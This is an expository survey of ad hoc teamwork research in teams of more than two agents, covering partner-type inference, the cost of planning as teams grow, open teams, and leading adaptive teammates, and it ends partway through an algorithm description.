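# Ad hoc teamwork in teams of more than two: inferring many partners and adapting to partners who adapt

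## The problem of cooperating with several unfamiliar partners

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation on a shared task between agents that meet for the first time and have had no chance to agree on a plan. The agents may be robots, computer programs or people. Most research focuses on designing one such agent, which has to do well with whatever partners it meets.

A search robot arriving at a collapsed building might find one other robot there, made by a different company. It can watch the other robot for a while, work out that it goes room by room from the north side, and start from the south. If it finds four robots from four makers, it has four habits to work out. One might go room by room, another might follow sounds, a third might head for wherever no other robot is standing, and the fourth might still be learning from the others which rooms are worth entering. The newcomer's designer could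 have trained it beforehand with many single partners, but hardly with every possible group of four. When the newcomer moves, the third robot moves too, which changes what the fourth learns. Cooperating with several unfamiliar partners therefore involves inferring who they are, preparing for the combinations that may occur, and steering or following partners who are also learning. These are separate difficulties, and a method can handle one but fail at another.

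From 2013 to 2015, RoboCup, an annual robotics competition, held a drop-in soccer contest in which real robots had to cooperate with several unfamiliar partners. Each team had five robots with identical bodies and, ideally, software from five different organisations. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) counts 56 entries from 30 organisations. Ordinary teams choose a goalkeeper in advance, but the drop-in teams had to do this on the field and could end up with no goalkeeper or several.

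### Terms

Ad hoc teamwork takes its name and usual definition from *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010), which challenged researchers to build an agent that collaborates efficiently and robustly with unknown teammates on tasks to which every member can contribute. The paper also proposed a way to compare such agents. An evaluator draws a competent team of two or more from a pool of potential teammates, replaces a random member with the agent under test, and records how the team does. The agent with the higher total over many tasks and teams is the better ad hoc team player. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) adds the assumptions that most later work shares: the teammates have not coordinated beforehand, the agent may influence what the others do but cannot rewrite how they decide, and all of them pursue a common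 objective, though some may have side goals that do not conflict with it.

The agent being designed is called the *ego agent*. Its policy, π_e, is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, and π_−e stands for its teammates' policies. If J(π_e, π_−e) is the team's expected score, a *best response* to π_−e is a policy that maximizes J with those teammates. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research in this field, uses this notation and scores an ego agent by its average J over teammates it never trained with. π_−e can cover one partner or several. When it covers several, the best response to the combination need not be the best response to any one of them. For example, keeping goal may be the best response to a partner who only attacks, but not when another teammate already keeps goal.

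A *type* is one way a partner might behave, which the ego agent treats as a hypothesis to test. A *joint type* assigns one type to every partner in the team.

A *convention* is an arbitrary but shared way of coordinating, such as which side of the road to drive on. Agents that learn together easily settle on conventions that no outsider knows. Researchers look for these private conventions by comparing two scores. Self-play pairs an agent with copies of itself or its training partners, while cross-play pairs it with agents from other training runs. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), for example, these are runs of the same method with different random seeds. A high self-play score and a low cross-play score indicate a private convention. A team of two can be mixed in only one way, but a team of five can range from four copies of one agent with a single stranger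 to five agents from five different runs.

*Zero-shot coordination* is the variant in which independently trained agents must coordinate at their first meeting. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked what learning rule several AI designers should all use if they cannot consult one another about the particular game. In this form, the agent has no time to learn about its partner during play, but it can assume that its partner was also designed to play with strangers. The term has since broadened. Early work tested agents only with partners from the same training algorithm, according to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), while later work includes partners trained by other methods and human players, which brings it close to ad hoc teamwork in general. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler,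 Chirra and colleagues (2026) require only that the agents come from independent developers.

A *co-adapting partner* changes its behaviour in response to what the other team members do, in ways that go beyond stepping aside to avoid a collision. In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues studied the pursuit game, where four predators must surround a moving prey on a grid. They measured how strongly the teammates' next moves depended on the ego agent's move and found a dependence between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though these teammates followed fixed rules and learned nothing over time. According to Stone and colleagues, an agent can learn a partner's fixed strategy and play the best response, but an adaptive partner makes even simple repeated games complicated to analyse. In 2022, Mirsky and colleagues knew of only one notable method designed for adaptive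 teammates.

### Four families of two-player method

Type inference starts from a list of types, each of which gives probabilities for a partner's next action. The ego agent assigns every type a starting probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. After each action it sees, it multiplies the probability of each type by the likelihood of that action under the type, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two types are equally likely at first, and a step to the right has probability 0.8 under one and 0.2 under the other, one such step raises the first type's probability to 0.8 and a second raises it to about 0.94. The agent then plans its moves by weighting each type by its probability. *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain* (Barrett, Stone and Kraus, 2011) used this procedure in the first experimental study of ad hoc teamwork. Its types included a greedy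 predator, which heads for the nearest free cell beside the prey, and a teammate-aware one, which leaves near cells to predators that have farther to travel. On a 5 by 5 grid, an agent that planned for greedy teammates when they were teammate-aware needed about ten steps to capture the prey, against fewer than six with the right model. In later versions, the agent learns its types from past teammates, or a neural network replaces the list with a learned, compressed description of the partner's behaviour.

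Other methods train the ego agent with a varied population of partners before it meets its actual teammates. In the simplest, Fictitious Co-Play, the designer trains many agents separately and keeps copies from several stages of their training, so that the population includes both clumsy and skilled partners. The ego agent is then trained to do well with all of them. More elaborate methods try to make the variety more useful. BRDiv, for example, favours a population in which each partner scores highly with its own best response and badly with the best responses to the others, so that no single way of playing suits every partner. The added complexity has not clearly improved results. When *JaxAHT* compared these methods with equal computing budgets, none was best on every task, and Fictitious Co-Play was among the strongest. In a larger team, the designer must also decide which partners to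 put together. The 2014 drop-in contest had 25 entrants, so each had 24 possible partners and 10,626 possible sets of four.

Another approach trains the ego agent not to rely on arbitrary conventions. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together learn to choose the same 1-point lever, but a stranger cannot know which one, and two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random expect to score about 0.11. Only the 0.9 lever has a unique value, so both strangers can choose it independently. Other-play leads the agent to this choice by training it with a partner whose view of the game is randomly relabelled in ways that don't affect the scores. A habit such as "always the third lever" then gives no advantage. If five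 players all had to match, choosing randomly among the nine would succeed on average once in 6,561 attempts, but choosing the 0.9 lever would still score 0.9.

The remaining family of methods deals with partners who learn, and chooses actions partly for their effect on what the partner will learn. In the wider study of learning agents, researchers call this *opponent shaping*, even when the other player is a partner. Peter Stone and Sarit Kraus analysed a case with a teacher, a learner and three slot-machine arms. The teacher knows the average payoff of each arm and may pull any of them. The learner may pull only the two worse arms, and always takes whichever has the better record so far. Suppose the averages are 10, 8 and 3, and the learner's one try at the middle arm paid only 2. The learner will now stay with the worst arm. If the teacher pulls the middle arm where the learner can see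 the result, the team gives up 2 points on average. If the learner then switches, the team gains about 5 on each of the learner's later pulls. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate*, set out this work explicitly for two-player teams. In a larger team, a second learner would see the same demonstration and might need a different one.

### Team sizes in the field so far

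Research on ad hoc teamwork has covered larger teams as well as pairs. Stone and colleagues listed the number of teammates among the features that distinguish ad hoc teamwork problems, though their own worked example had two agents. The first experiments, in the pursuit game, put one ego agent with three teammates. In level-based foraging, another early test, agents of differing skill collect food and have to decide when and with whom to join forces, a choice that only arises with several potential partners. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues used simulated soccer with two or four attackers. The survey by Mirsky and colleagues also lists flocks, and wildfire-fighting teams with large numbers of agents, some of whom leave or arrive during the task. Teams whose size or membership changes are called open teams.

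The ego agent had less to infer than the size of these teams may suggest. In the soccer simulations, all of its teammates came from the same team, drawn from seven competition teams, so it had to distinguish seven hypotheses whether it had one teammate or three. Most of the 2011 pursuit tests likewise used three teammates of the same kind. The one pursuit test with mixed teammates and the RoboCup drop-in games are clearer precedents for cooperating with several independent, unfamiliar partners.

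The newer literature on zero-shot coordination has focused mostly on pairs. Hu and colleagues stated their problem for any number of agents but presented their method for two, "for ease of notation". Five years later, Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents*, found that existing work still mostly centred on two agents, and responded with a version of the cooking game Overcooked for larger groups. In N-agent ad hoc teamwork, a recent strand of research, the designer controls several members of the team. But *JaxAHT*, which defines ad hoc teamwork for N agents, still pairs one ego agent with one teammate in its benchmark.

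### What "extending to n players" could mean

The weakest claim about extending ad hoc teamwork to larger teams is that the definition still applies. Stone and colleagues' scoring procedure and the problem statement for other-play both apply to teams of any size. Extending a definition this way may require only a change of notation, and it leaves open whether any agent can do the task well.

A stronger claim is that the computation remains feasible as the team grows. The evidence for this is the running time, or the number of cases to consider, at each team size. In the pursuit game on a 5 by 5 grid, each added predator multiplies the number of possible arrangements of the players by 25. With four predators and one prey, an exact solution took about twelve hours on a computing cluster.

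Experiments must test whether performance holds up, and they need a fair standard of comparison because a large team may score differently from a small one however good the ego agent is. One solution is to divide the score by what a best response would have achieved with the same teammates. Researchers can usually only estimate that figure, and even with a single teammate some agents in the *JaxAHT* benchmark beat the estimate. Larger teams also need more testing. Genter and colleagues report that organisers of a simulated RoboCup league with eleven players a side had to play about half of all possible team pairings before the drop-in results stabilised. The contest with real robots could not be nearly as thorough. In 2014 it had time for 15 games, but 27 were needed just for every robot to play with every other once.

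Finally, a guarantee proved for two agents may also hold for larger teams. Hu and colleagues proved that if one of two agents uses other-play, its partner can do no better than to use it too. Establishing the same result for five agents would require another proof. Good scores in five-agent simulations would be encouraging, but they would cover only the partners and tasks tested. Even a theorem that holds for every team size may describe a policy that nobody can compute.

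When Barrett, Stone and Kraus let each of three teammates have any of four types, the number of possible teams rose from 4 to 64. The definition of the problem needed no change, but they could not solve the game exactly for all 64 combinations, as they had for uniform teams on the smallest grid. They instead used a planner that simulates many continuations of the game, drawing the teammates' types at random according to their current probabilities. On a 20 by 20 grid, the planner's team caught the prey in about 20 steps, compared with 96 for an agent that copied one of the four types at random. Without an exact solution for comparison, they could not tell how much better a perfect player would have done.

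## How the cost of identifying teammates grows with team size

Barrett, Stone and Kraus's agent faced 64 possible teams (4 × 4 × 4) because each of its three teammates could be any of four types. In general, the ego agent in a team of n has n − 1 partners, so if each partner can be any of k types, there are k^(n−1) joint types.

Sometimes the ego agent only needs to know how many partners of each type it has, because two partners could swap types without changing the team's prospects. To count these cases, draw the partners as n − 1 identical dots in a row and place k − 1 dividers among them. The dots before the first divider are partners of the first type, those between the first and second dividers are partners of the second type, and so on. The row has n + k − 2 positions, and k − 1 of them hold dividers. The number of cases is therefore C(n+k−2, k−1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways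 to pick b things from a. With five types, the two counts soon move far apart:

| Team size n | Joint types | Cases if only the number of each type matters | Bits needed to single out one joint type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 625 | 70 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 1,953,125 | 715 | 20.9 |

The same formulas count the combinations of partners that a designer could train an agent with.

Both formulas hold k fixed, but a larger team can also give each partner more ways to behave. Suppose four of the five types ignore the other agents and the fifth follows one agent. In a pair, the partner can only follow the ego agent. In a team of ten, each partner could follow any of nine others, so each has 13 possible types and the nine partners together have about 10.6 billion joint types. Counting how many partners have each type doesn't help much here, because it matters who is following whom.

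### How many observations it takes

Distinguishing many hypotheses doesn't necessarily require many observations. The last column of the table gives the information needed in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. If all joint types are equally likely, the ego agent needs (n − 1) log2 k bits. This grows linearly with the number of partners, while the number of joint types grows exponentially.

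If the ego agent sees what every partner does at every step, it also learns about all of them at once. Take two equally likely types again, one of which steps right with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Suppose each partner keeps making the move its true type favours. After three steps, the ego agent is 98.5% sure of any one partner's type. With nine partners, it is 87% sure of all nine types after three steps and 99% sure after five, so it needs two more steps to be about as sure of nine partners as of one.

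Identifying teammates takes longer when the only evidence is about the team as a whole. If the ego agent learns only whether each attempt at a task succeeded, it gains at most one bit of information per attempt. Identifying nine partners with five possible types each would take about 21 attempts on average, even if every result were as informative as possible.

A few extra steps can also matter when the task is short. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) compares planners for one agent crossing a grid among others whose types it doesn't know. Given enough rounds, its beliefs should settle on the others' true types. The difficult cases are small, crowded grids where it has few steps to learn from. There, even an agent that plans indefinitely far ahead easily gets stuck if it doesn't update its beliefs. These examples had at most three other agents.

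### Keeping a separate belief for each partner

An ego agent in a team of ten could store a probability for each of the 1,953,125 joint types. Under two conditions, it can store nine lists of five probabilities instead and lose nothing. First, the partners' types must be independent at the start, so that learning one partner's type would tell the ego agent nothing about another's. Second, the ego agent must see each partner's own actions. The starting probability of a joint type is then a product with one factor for each partner. The likelihood of the observed actions is also such a product, because each partner chooses according to its own type and the history so far. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which gives another product:

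P(θ_1, …, θ_(n−1) | H) = P(θ_1 | H) × … × P(θ_(n−1) | H)

Here θ_j is the type of partner j and H is the history. The ego agent can update each list separately and multiply one entry from each when it needs the probability of a particular team.

According to *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015), most work on type inference assumes that agents' types are independent. Partners can still react to one another, or even copy one another, under this assumption, because a type can be a rule for responding to everything the other agents have done.

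Albrecht and colleagues also proved that separate beliefs eventually give accurate predictions if the partners' types stay fixed and the ego agent has not ruled out any type in advance. The ego agent may still never learn what the types are. In one of their examples, the partner has one of two possible types, which respond to an uncooperative move by switching permanently to another action with probability 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. Once the partner has switched, both types behave identically, so further observation cannot distinguish them, but the ego agent can predict the partner's actions without knowing its type.

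These results also assume that every partner's true type is on the ego agent's list, which is harder to ensure in a larger team. If the list covers any one partner with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it covers all four partners in a team of five with probability 0.66 and all nine in a team of ten with probability 0.39. One missing type can make the task impossible. In *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019) describe an ego agent that has to choose the same action as a partner who alternates left, right, left, right. The only type on its list alternates in the opposite order, so the ego agent makes the wrong choice every time. They suggest adding a model to the list that learns from the partner's behaviour.

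### When separate beliefs go wrong

The first condition fails when the partners' types are correlated. In a three-player game that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy analyse, the two partners receive new types in every round. One always gets a type that plays A and the other a type that plays B, and both arrangements are equally likely. An ego agent with separate beliefs about each partner correctly learns that each plays A half the time. It multiplies these probabilities and concludes that both play A in a quarter of rounds, although they never both play A.

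A belief over joint types can learn the correct pattern. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy proved this for cases where, in the long run, each type's choice is predictable and no two types of the same player choose the same action. However, the storage a joint belief needs grows exponentially with the number of players, rather than linearly as it does for separate beliefs. The ego agent can save time by calculating each partner's action probabilities once and reusing them in every combination of types, but it must still store a probability for each combination.

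Correlation can also make identification easier if the ego agent knows about it in advance. In the soccer simulations by Barrett and colleagues, the agent knew that all its teammates came from a single team.

Separate beliefs about each partner can also fail when the partners' types are independent at the start, if the ego agent sees only a shared result. Suppose two partners are each competent with probability 1/2, and a task succeeds exactly when both are. Four cases are equally likely: both are competent, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. If the team fails the task, the first case is ruled out and the other three have probability 1/3 each. Each partner is competent in exactly one of those three, so each is competent with probability 1/3. Multiplying these figures gives a probability of 1/9 that both are competent, but the true probability is 0 because the failure ruled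 that case out.

An ego agent with separate beliefs would expect the same pair to succeed one time in nine if they tried again. It would also learn less from later evidence. If it watched the first partner alone and found that partner competent, the second must have caused the failure, but the agent would still give the second a 1/3 probability of being competent.

*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder setting, in which the ego agent joins an existing team and sees neither its teammates' actions nor the full state of the environment. A neural network trained on past experience identifies which team the agent has joined. Treating the team as a unit avoids combining individual types, but it requires the ego agent to have met that team, or one much like it, before.

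### Choosing an action has its own cost

After identifying its partners, the ego agent still has to choose an action. To find the best one exactly, it would have to consider every combination of actions its partners might take, the states these could lead to, everyone's next actions, and so on. Albrecht and colleagues point out that the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of players. Nine partners with five actions each can make 1,953,125 joint moves at every step. Knowing every partner's type doesn't reduce that number if the types choose at random among all five actions.

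Planners usually avoid the full calculation by sampling possible continuations, as Barrett, Stone and Kraus did. The usual method, Monte Carlo tree search, records how well each action has done on average in each state that the simulations reach. But the number of states that can follow a single action grows exponentially with the number of partners. With ten partners and five actions each, there could be nearly ten million. A planner with time for only 100 simulations would rarely reach the same state twice, so its averages would be unreliable.

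In 2018, Shafipour Yourdshahi, Pinder and colleagues observed in *Towards Large Scale Ad-hoc Teamwork* that earlier type-based work had not gone beyond four agents. In their version of the search tree, UCT-H, each node represents only the sequence of actions the ego agent has taken so far in the simulation. An ego agent with five actions therefore has five branches at each node, however large the team is. Each simulation still samples the partners' moves, but results for the same sequence of ego actions are averaged together even when the partners moved differently.

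They tested it in level-based foraging on a 20 by 20 grid. The ego agent had to estimate each partner's type, skill and field of vision. There were two types of leader, which choose items to collect, and two types of follower, which go to help others. UCT-H and the usual tree search each ran 100 simulations per move. With two other agents, UCT-H's teams finished in about 35% fewer steps than the usual search's teams, and with ten, about 65% fewer. UCT-H's memory use stayed roughly constant, while that of the usual search rose steeply above eight agents. The two took about the same time per move.

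In exchange, UCT-H's plans are less flexible because their later moves cannot depend on what the partners do in between, although it makes a new plan after each real step. This would matter most in tasks where the right second move depends on a partner's first. The experiment used 15 random scenarios for each setting. It compared UCT-H only with another approximate planner, so it doesn't show how close either came to a best response.

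### Partners who model one another

The types so far have followed given rules. A partner may also try to predict what everyone else will do, and the ego agent may have to predict that partner's conclusions. The interactive POMDP formally models this problem.

A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes one agent that cannot see the state of the world directly. The agent has a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, and updates it after every action and observation. It chooses actions that maximize its expected reward over time. In a standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and earns 10 if it opens the other. It can also give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which it hears from the tiger's side 85% of the time. With only one move left, it should open a door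 only if it is at least 90% sure the prize is behind it.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) accounts for a second agent by making possible models of that agent part of the uncertain state. Some models are simple, such as one in which the other agent picks its actions at random. Others describe a rational agent with its own belief and a *frame*, which covers its possible actions, its senses, its goals and how it thinks the world works. The ego agent's belief then covers combinations of a world state and one model for each other agent.

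To update this belief, the ego agent first calculates how likely the other agent is to take each action under each model, then predicts how the two agents' actions would change the world. Next, it considers each observation the other agent might have made and updates the belief inside the model accordingly. Finally, it compares the predictions with its own observation and adjusts the probabilities. In a two-agent version of the tiger game, for instance, either agent may hear a door creak. A creak suggests that the other agent has opened a door, after which the tiger's location is redrawn at random and earlier growls no longer help locate it. The ego agent has to consider both this possibility and which growls the other agent has heard.

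The other agent's belief may include beliefs about the ego agent's models, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit this nesting to a finite number of levels. An agent at level 0 treats everyone else as noise in the environment, an agent at level 1 models the others as level 0, and so on. If there are M models at each level, solving a two-agent problem at level l means solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. An agent that stops at a given level may fail to predict one that reasons more deeply.

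Larger teams multiply the work at every level of nesting, because each model of a partner has to include models of the n − 1 agents around that partner. If there are M models per agent and l levels, and no model can be reused, the total grows like ((n − 1)M)^l. With five models per agent and two levels, that is 25 models in a pair, 400 in a team of five and 2,025 in a team of ten. With three levels, the figures are 125, 8,000 and 91,125. These totals count each model separately, but a belief over combinations of the partners' models can be larger still, since it covers M^(n−1) combinations for each state of the world.

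### Counting actions instead of agents

*Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (Sonu, Chen and Doshi, 2015) showed that a planner can avoid much of this growth when the task has the right structure. In its example, the police have two troops of riot officers to send to three protest sites, where the protest may have low, medium or high intensity. Each protester has one of two frames, peaceful or disruptive.

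The method starts from a separate belief about each protester's model. The protest problem has 27 states, so with nine other agents and five possible models for each, a joint belief over the state and all the agents' models would hold about 53 million numbers. Keeping a separate belief about each agent's model for each state reduces this to 1,242.

The method then uses anonymity. The police care how many disruptive protesters arrive at a site, not which ones. The planner can therefore replace the list of who does what with a *configuration*, which records how many agents of each frame take each action. Nine agents with the same frame and five actions have 715 possible configurations, compared with 1,953,125 joint actions. These numbers match the table of types because the counting problem is the same.

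To find the probability of each configuration, the planner adds the agents one at a time, without listing the combinations of individuals. If two protesters will each come to a site with probability 0.6, the chances of 0, 1 or 2 arrivals are 0.16, 0.48 and 0.36. Adding a third protester, who comes with probability 0.5, makes the chances of 0, 1, 2 or 3 arrivals 0.08, 0.32, 0.42 and 0.18.

Sonu and colleagues also use context-specific independence, which means that in a given situation many actions make no difference. For example, how well policing works at one site does not depend on protesters moving between the other two. If both troops are at a site, they can calm any protest there, so the number of protesters no longer matters. The planner can therefore group the irrelevant actions into a single category.

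They compared this planner with one that used neither anonymity nor context-specific independence. These were the running times when the police planned two or three steps ahead:

| Protesters | Standard planner, two steps | With structure, two steps | Standard planner, three steps | With structure, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 s | 0.55 s | 19 s | 17 s |
| 3 | 3 s | 0.56 s | 38 s | 17 s |
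| 4 | 39 s | 0.57 s | 223 s | 17 s |
| 5 | 603 s | 0.60 s | 2,480 s | 18 s |

Both planners found policies with the same expected value in every case, which agrees with a proof by Sonu and colleagues that the shorter calculation is exact when the structure is present. For larger crowds, they also had to sample future observations to limit how many the planner considered, so those results are approximate. With sampling, the planner handled more than 1,000 protesters in about 4.5 hours, or about 7 hours when it planned four steps ahead.

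The running time grows only polynomially with the number of agents, but the degree of the polynomial depends on how many combinations of frame and action matter in any one situation. With N other agents and v such combinations, the planner has to consider up to C(N+v, v) configurations. For 1,000 other agents, that is 1,001 configurations when one combination matters, 501,501 when two do, and about 42 billion when four do. The calculation assumes that the agents' models are independent given the state of the world. Two protesters who have agreed to move together would break this assumption, unless the designer adds models in which a common signal directs them both.

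The experiment measured how much computation it takes to plan around many other agents. It did not test whether the planner would make a good teammate, since the police and the protesters were not a team. Anonymity can also save computation when agents cooperate. *Exploiting Anonymity in Approximate Linear Programming* (Robbel, Oliehoek and Kochenderfer, 2015) uses it to control the spread of a disease through a network, where the risk to a healthy node depends on how many of its neighbours are infected. The method ran about ten times faster than the standard one on networks of 30 nodes, and it could solve a densely connected problem with 50 nodes and 25 cooperating agents. One planner chose all 25 agents' actions, so it had no unfamiliar partners to identify.

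### Modelling only some of the partners

In an open team, the ego agent also has to work out who is present. If "absent" is added to five possible types, a team of ten has 6^9, or about ten million, joint possibilities instead of two million. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem with simulated wildfires. Firefighters leave to recharge when they run out of suppressant, then come back. They cannot communicate and may not be able to see one another through the smoke. Recording whether each of 40 neighbours is present would multiply the number of states by more than a trillion. The paper instead puts this information inside the model of each neighbour, so the problem grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours.

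They then reduced the number of models by borrowing from opinion polling. The ego agent models a random sample of its neighbours in detail. In each simulated continuation, it finds what share of the sample would fight each fire or be away recharging. It uses these shares as probabilities to draw an action for every neighbour with the same frame, then counts how many take each action. The method therefore also depends on anonymity.

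Their first theorem gives the sample size. Let N be the number of neighbours with a given frame and e the largest acceptable error in the estimated share taking any action. The sample must have at least

N q² / (N − 1 + q²), where q = t / (2e)

and t is a standard statistical value, close to 2 for 95% confidence. For 50 neighbours and an error of 0.1, the ego agent has to model 34. If it accepts an error of 0.2, it has to model 18. For 1,000 neighbours, a sample of about 90 is enough for an error of 0.1, since the size of a poll depends little on the size of a large population.

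Modelling only a sample of partners saves almost nothing in a small team. For an error of 0.1, an ego agent with nine partners would have to model all nine. Variety also reduces the savings, because the formula applies to each frame separately. If the 50 neighbours are split into five frames of ten, the ego agent has to model all 50. The theorem covers only the error from sampling, so a larger sample won't correct models that are wrong about how firefighters behave.

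A second theorem bounds the reward the ego agent can lose by sampling. The bound is proportional to the number of configurations times the largest error in any one configuration's probability. The test problems had between 15,256 and 9,662,576 configurations. In the largest, each probability would have to be accurate to about one part in ten million before the theorem ruled out even the worst possible loss. The theorem shows that the loss shrinks as the estimates improve, but the bound is too loose to give a useful guarantee for a particular large team.

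The simulations were more encouraging. Eck and colleagues ran five firefighting scenarios with up to 50 agents, which allow as many as 10^30 joint actions. The smallest fires needed at least 10 agents working together, and the largest needed 30. An earlier planner for open teams, which works out its whole plan before acting, still had no usable plan for just 10 agents after almost a week. The new planner ran for 5 seconds, or 20 in one scenario. It earned more reward than both comparison methods in four scenarios and tied with the better one in the fifth.

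In the four more complicated scenarios, agents did better when they modelled fewer neighbours. Their planning time was fixed, so running fewer models let them simulate more continuations. In the simplest scenario, they had time for enough simulations anyway, and they did worse when they modelled fewer neighbours. The best number of neighbours to model therefore depends on the time available as well as on the error the designer will accept.

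These scores compare groups of agents that all plan by the same method, so they do not measure how one such agent would do among firefighters built by several developers. The agents also knew who might take part, since members could leave and return but nobody new could join.

*Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (2026) reports on a contest for agents in open systems, with tasks in wildfire fighting, cybersecurity and ride-sharing. In the wildfire task, agents and fires come and go, and a bonus track also lets the agents' capabilities change. If a partner's capabilities can change, evidence about its type goes out of date, and the ego agent may never finish identifying it.

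*PLATO* (2026) presents a learning method for systems in which both agents and tasks may appear or disappear. *TANDEM* (2026) provides a formal model of the same situation. An agent in this model leaves only when circumstances force it to, as when a firefighter runs out of suppressant, and returns with its earlier history intact. The model extends the decentralised POMDP, where designers usually plan the whole team's behaviour together, so it addresses changing membership more directly than unfamiliar partners.

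### Tasks that lack the necessary structure

Anonymity does not help when it matters which agent does what. A team that needs one goalkeeper, one defender and three attackers cannot treat its members as interchangeable if only one of them can keep goal. In the extreme case, every partner has different abilities and therefore its own frame, so there are as many configurations as joint actions, and counting how many partners take each action does not reduce the number of cases to consider. Context-specific independence does not hold when nearly everyone's action affects the result in nearly every situation, as when several robots carry one large object and each has to adjust to all the others. Learned models that consider partners in pairs have a similar problem when a result depends on three or more agents at once.

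Sampling is unsafe when one partner can make the whole team fail. Suppose 50 robots must all work for a lift to succeed, and one is faulty. A random sample of 34 misses the faulty robot 32% of the time. The ego agent would then estimate that 100% of the robots work, when the true share is 98%. The estimate is well within the permitted error of 0.1, but the lift will fail.

Holding a separate belief about each partner is unreliable when the ego agent sees only what the group achieves together. It is also misleading when partners share a hidden plan or come from the same maker without the ego agent knowing.

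A drop-in soccer team of five robots from different makers has several of these features. Four partners are too few for sampling to help, and counting helps little because they differ in role and ability. The ego agent can usually see what each teammate does, so it can keep a separate belief about each one. If there are five types, this takes 20 probabilities instead of 625. Planning still requires a lot of computation. If each teammate has five actions, there are 625 joint moves to consider one step ahead and about 244 million sequences of them three steps ahead.

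## What proofs show changes between two agents and three

Proofs about small games show that once a team has three members, an ego agent can be unable to bring the team to its best outcome, even if it knows exactly how its teammates behave and has unlimited time to plan. In one set of games, the ego agent tries to lead teammates who adapt to it. In another, the designer controls two of the three agents and must decide whether to give both the same policy.

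### Leading one teammate

*Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) studies a repeated common-interest game, in which all players receive the same payoff. In each round, a leader and a follower choose actions at the same time. The follower expects the leader to repeat its last action, so it plays the best response to that action. The leader, which is the ego agent, knows the payoffs and the follower's rule but cannot send messages.

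This leader can always reach the best joint action in at most two steps. It first plays its own part of that joint action, whatever the follower is doing. In the next round the follower responds with the other part, and the two can keep playing that joint action.

The most direct route is sometimes more expensive than a detour. Suppose the payoffs are as follows and the team starts at (a0, b0):

| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
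|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| b1 | 1 | 30 | 33 |
| b2 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

If the leader switches directly to a2, the team earns 0 in the next round and 40 from then on. If the leader plays a1 first, the team earns 10, then 33, then 40. Counting the starting round, the direct route loses 55 points compared with earning 40 every round, and the detour loses 52. Stone and colleagues proved that the route that loses the fewest points never has more steps than the smaller of the two agents' numbers of actions, so a computer can find it quickly. They also generated 1,000 random games with ten actions per agent. In 928 of them, the best route from at least one starting point took more than two steps, but it never took more than five.

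### How two followers get stuck

The guarantee disappears when there is a second follower, as Agmon and Stone (2012) showed in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates*. In their example, the leader chooses a0 or a1, and the followers B and C each have two actions:

| | a0, c0 | a0, c1 | a1, c0 | a1, c1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| b1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

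The team starts at (a0, b0, c0), where the payoff is 5. B expects the others to repeat a0 and c0, so it compares 5 for b0 with 1 for b1 and stays at b0. C expects a0 and b0, compares 5 for c0 with 2 for c1, and stays at c0. If the leader switches to a1, the payoff rises to 8. B now compares 8 with 4, C compares 8 with 6, and both stay. The leader has no other action, so the best it can do is play a1 for a payoff of 8 every round, and the team never reaches the payoff of 20.

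To earn 20, B and C would have to switch together, but each expects to lose by switching alone. A situation where no player can gain by changing alone is called a Nash equilibrium. Two-agent games have poor equilibria too, such as (a0, b0), the starting point of the earlier example. There the leader can escape by switching first and accepting a loss until the follower joins it. With two followers, the leader can still switch first, but B and C also wait for each other.

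The outcome depends on where the followers start. If they begin at b1 and c1, they stay there and the leader can earn 20 at once. If B begins at b0 and C at c1, B responds to c1 by moving to b1, while C responds to b0 by moving to c0. They then switch back, and the payoff alternates between 4 and 6 for as long as the leader plays a1.

### Finding the best outcome within reach

Since the best joint action may be unreachable, Agmon and Stone had the leader aim for the *optimal steady cycle* instead. A *steady cycle* is a sequence of joint actions that the team can repeat forever, given how the followers respond. It can be a single joint action, such as the one with a payoff of 8, or a longer sequence, such as the alternation between payoffs of 4 and 6. The optimal steady cycle has the highest average payoff among those the team can reach from its starting point.

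To find it, their algorithm draws a graph with one point for each joint action. The current joint action determines what the followers do next, so the only choice left is the leader's. Each point therefore has one outgoing arrow for each of the leader's actions. The cost of an arrow is the difference between the best payoff in the game and the payoff at the arrow's end. The algorithm then takes three steps:

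1. It removes every point that the team cannot reach from the start.
2. It finds the cycle with the lowest average cost among the remaining points.
3. It finds the cheapest path from the start to that cycle.

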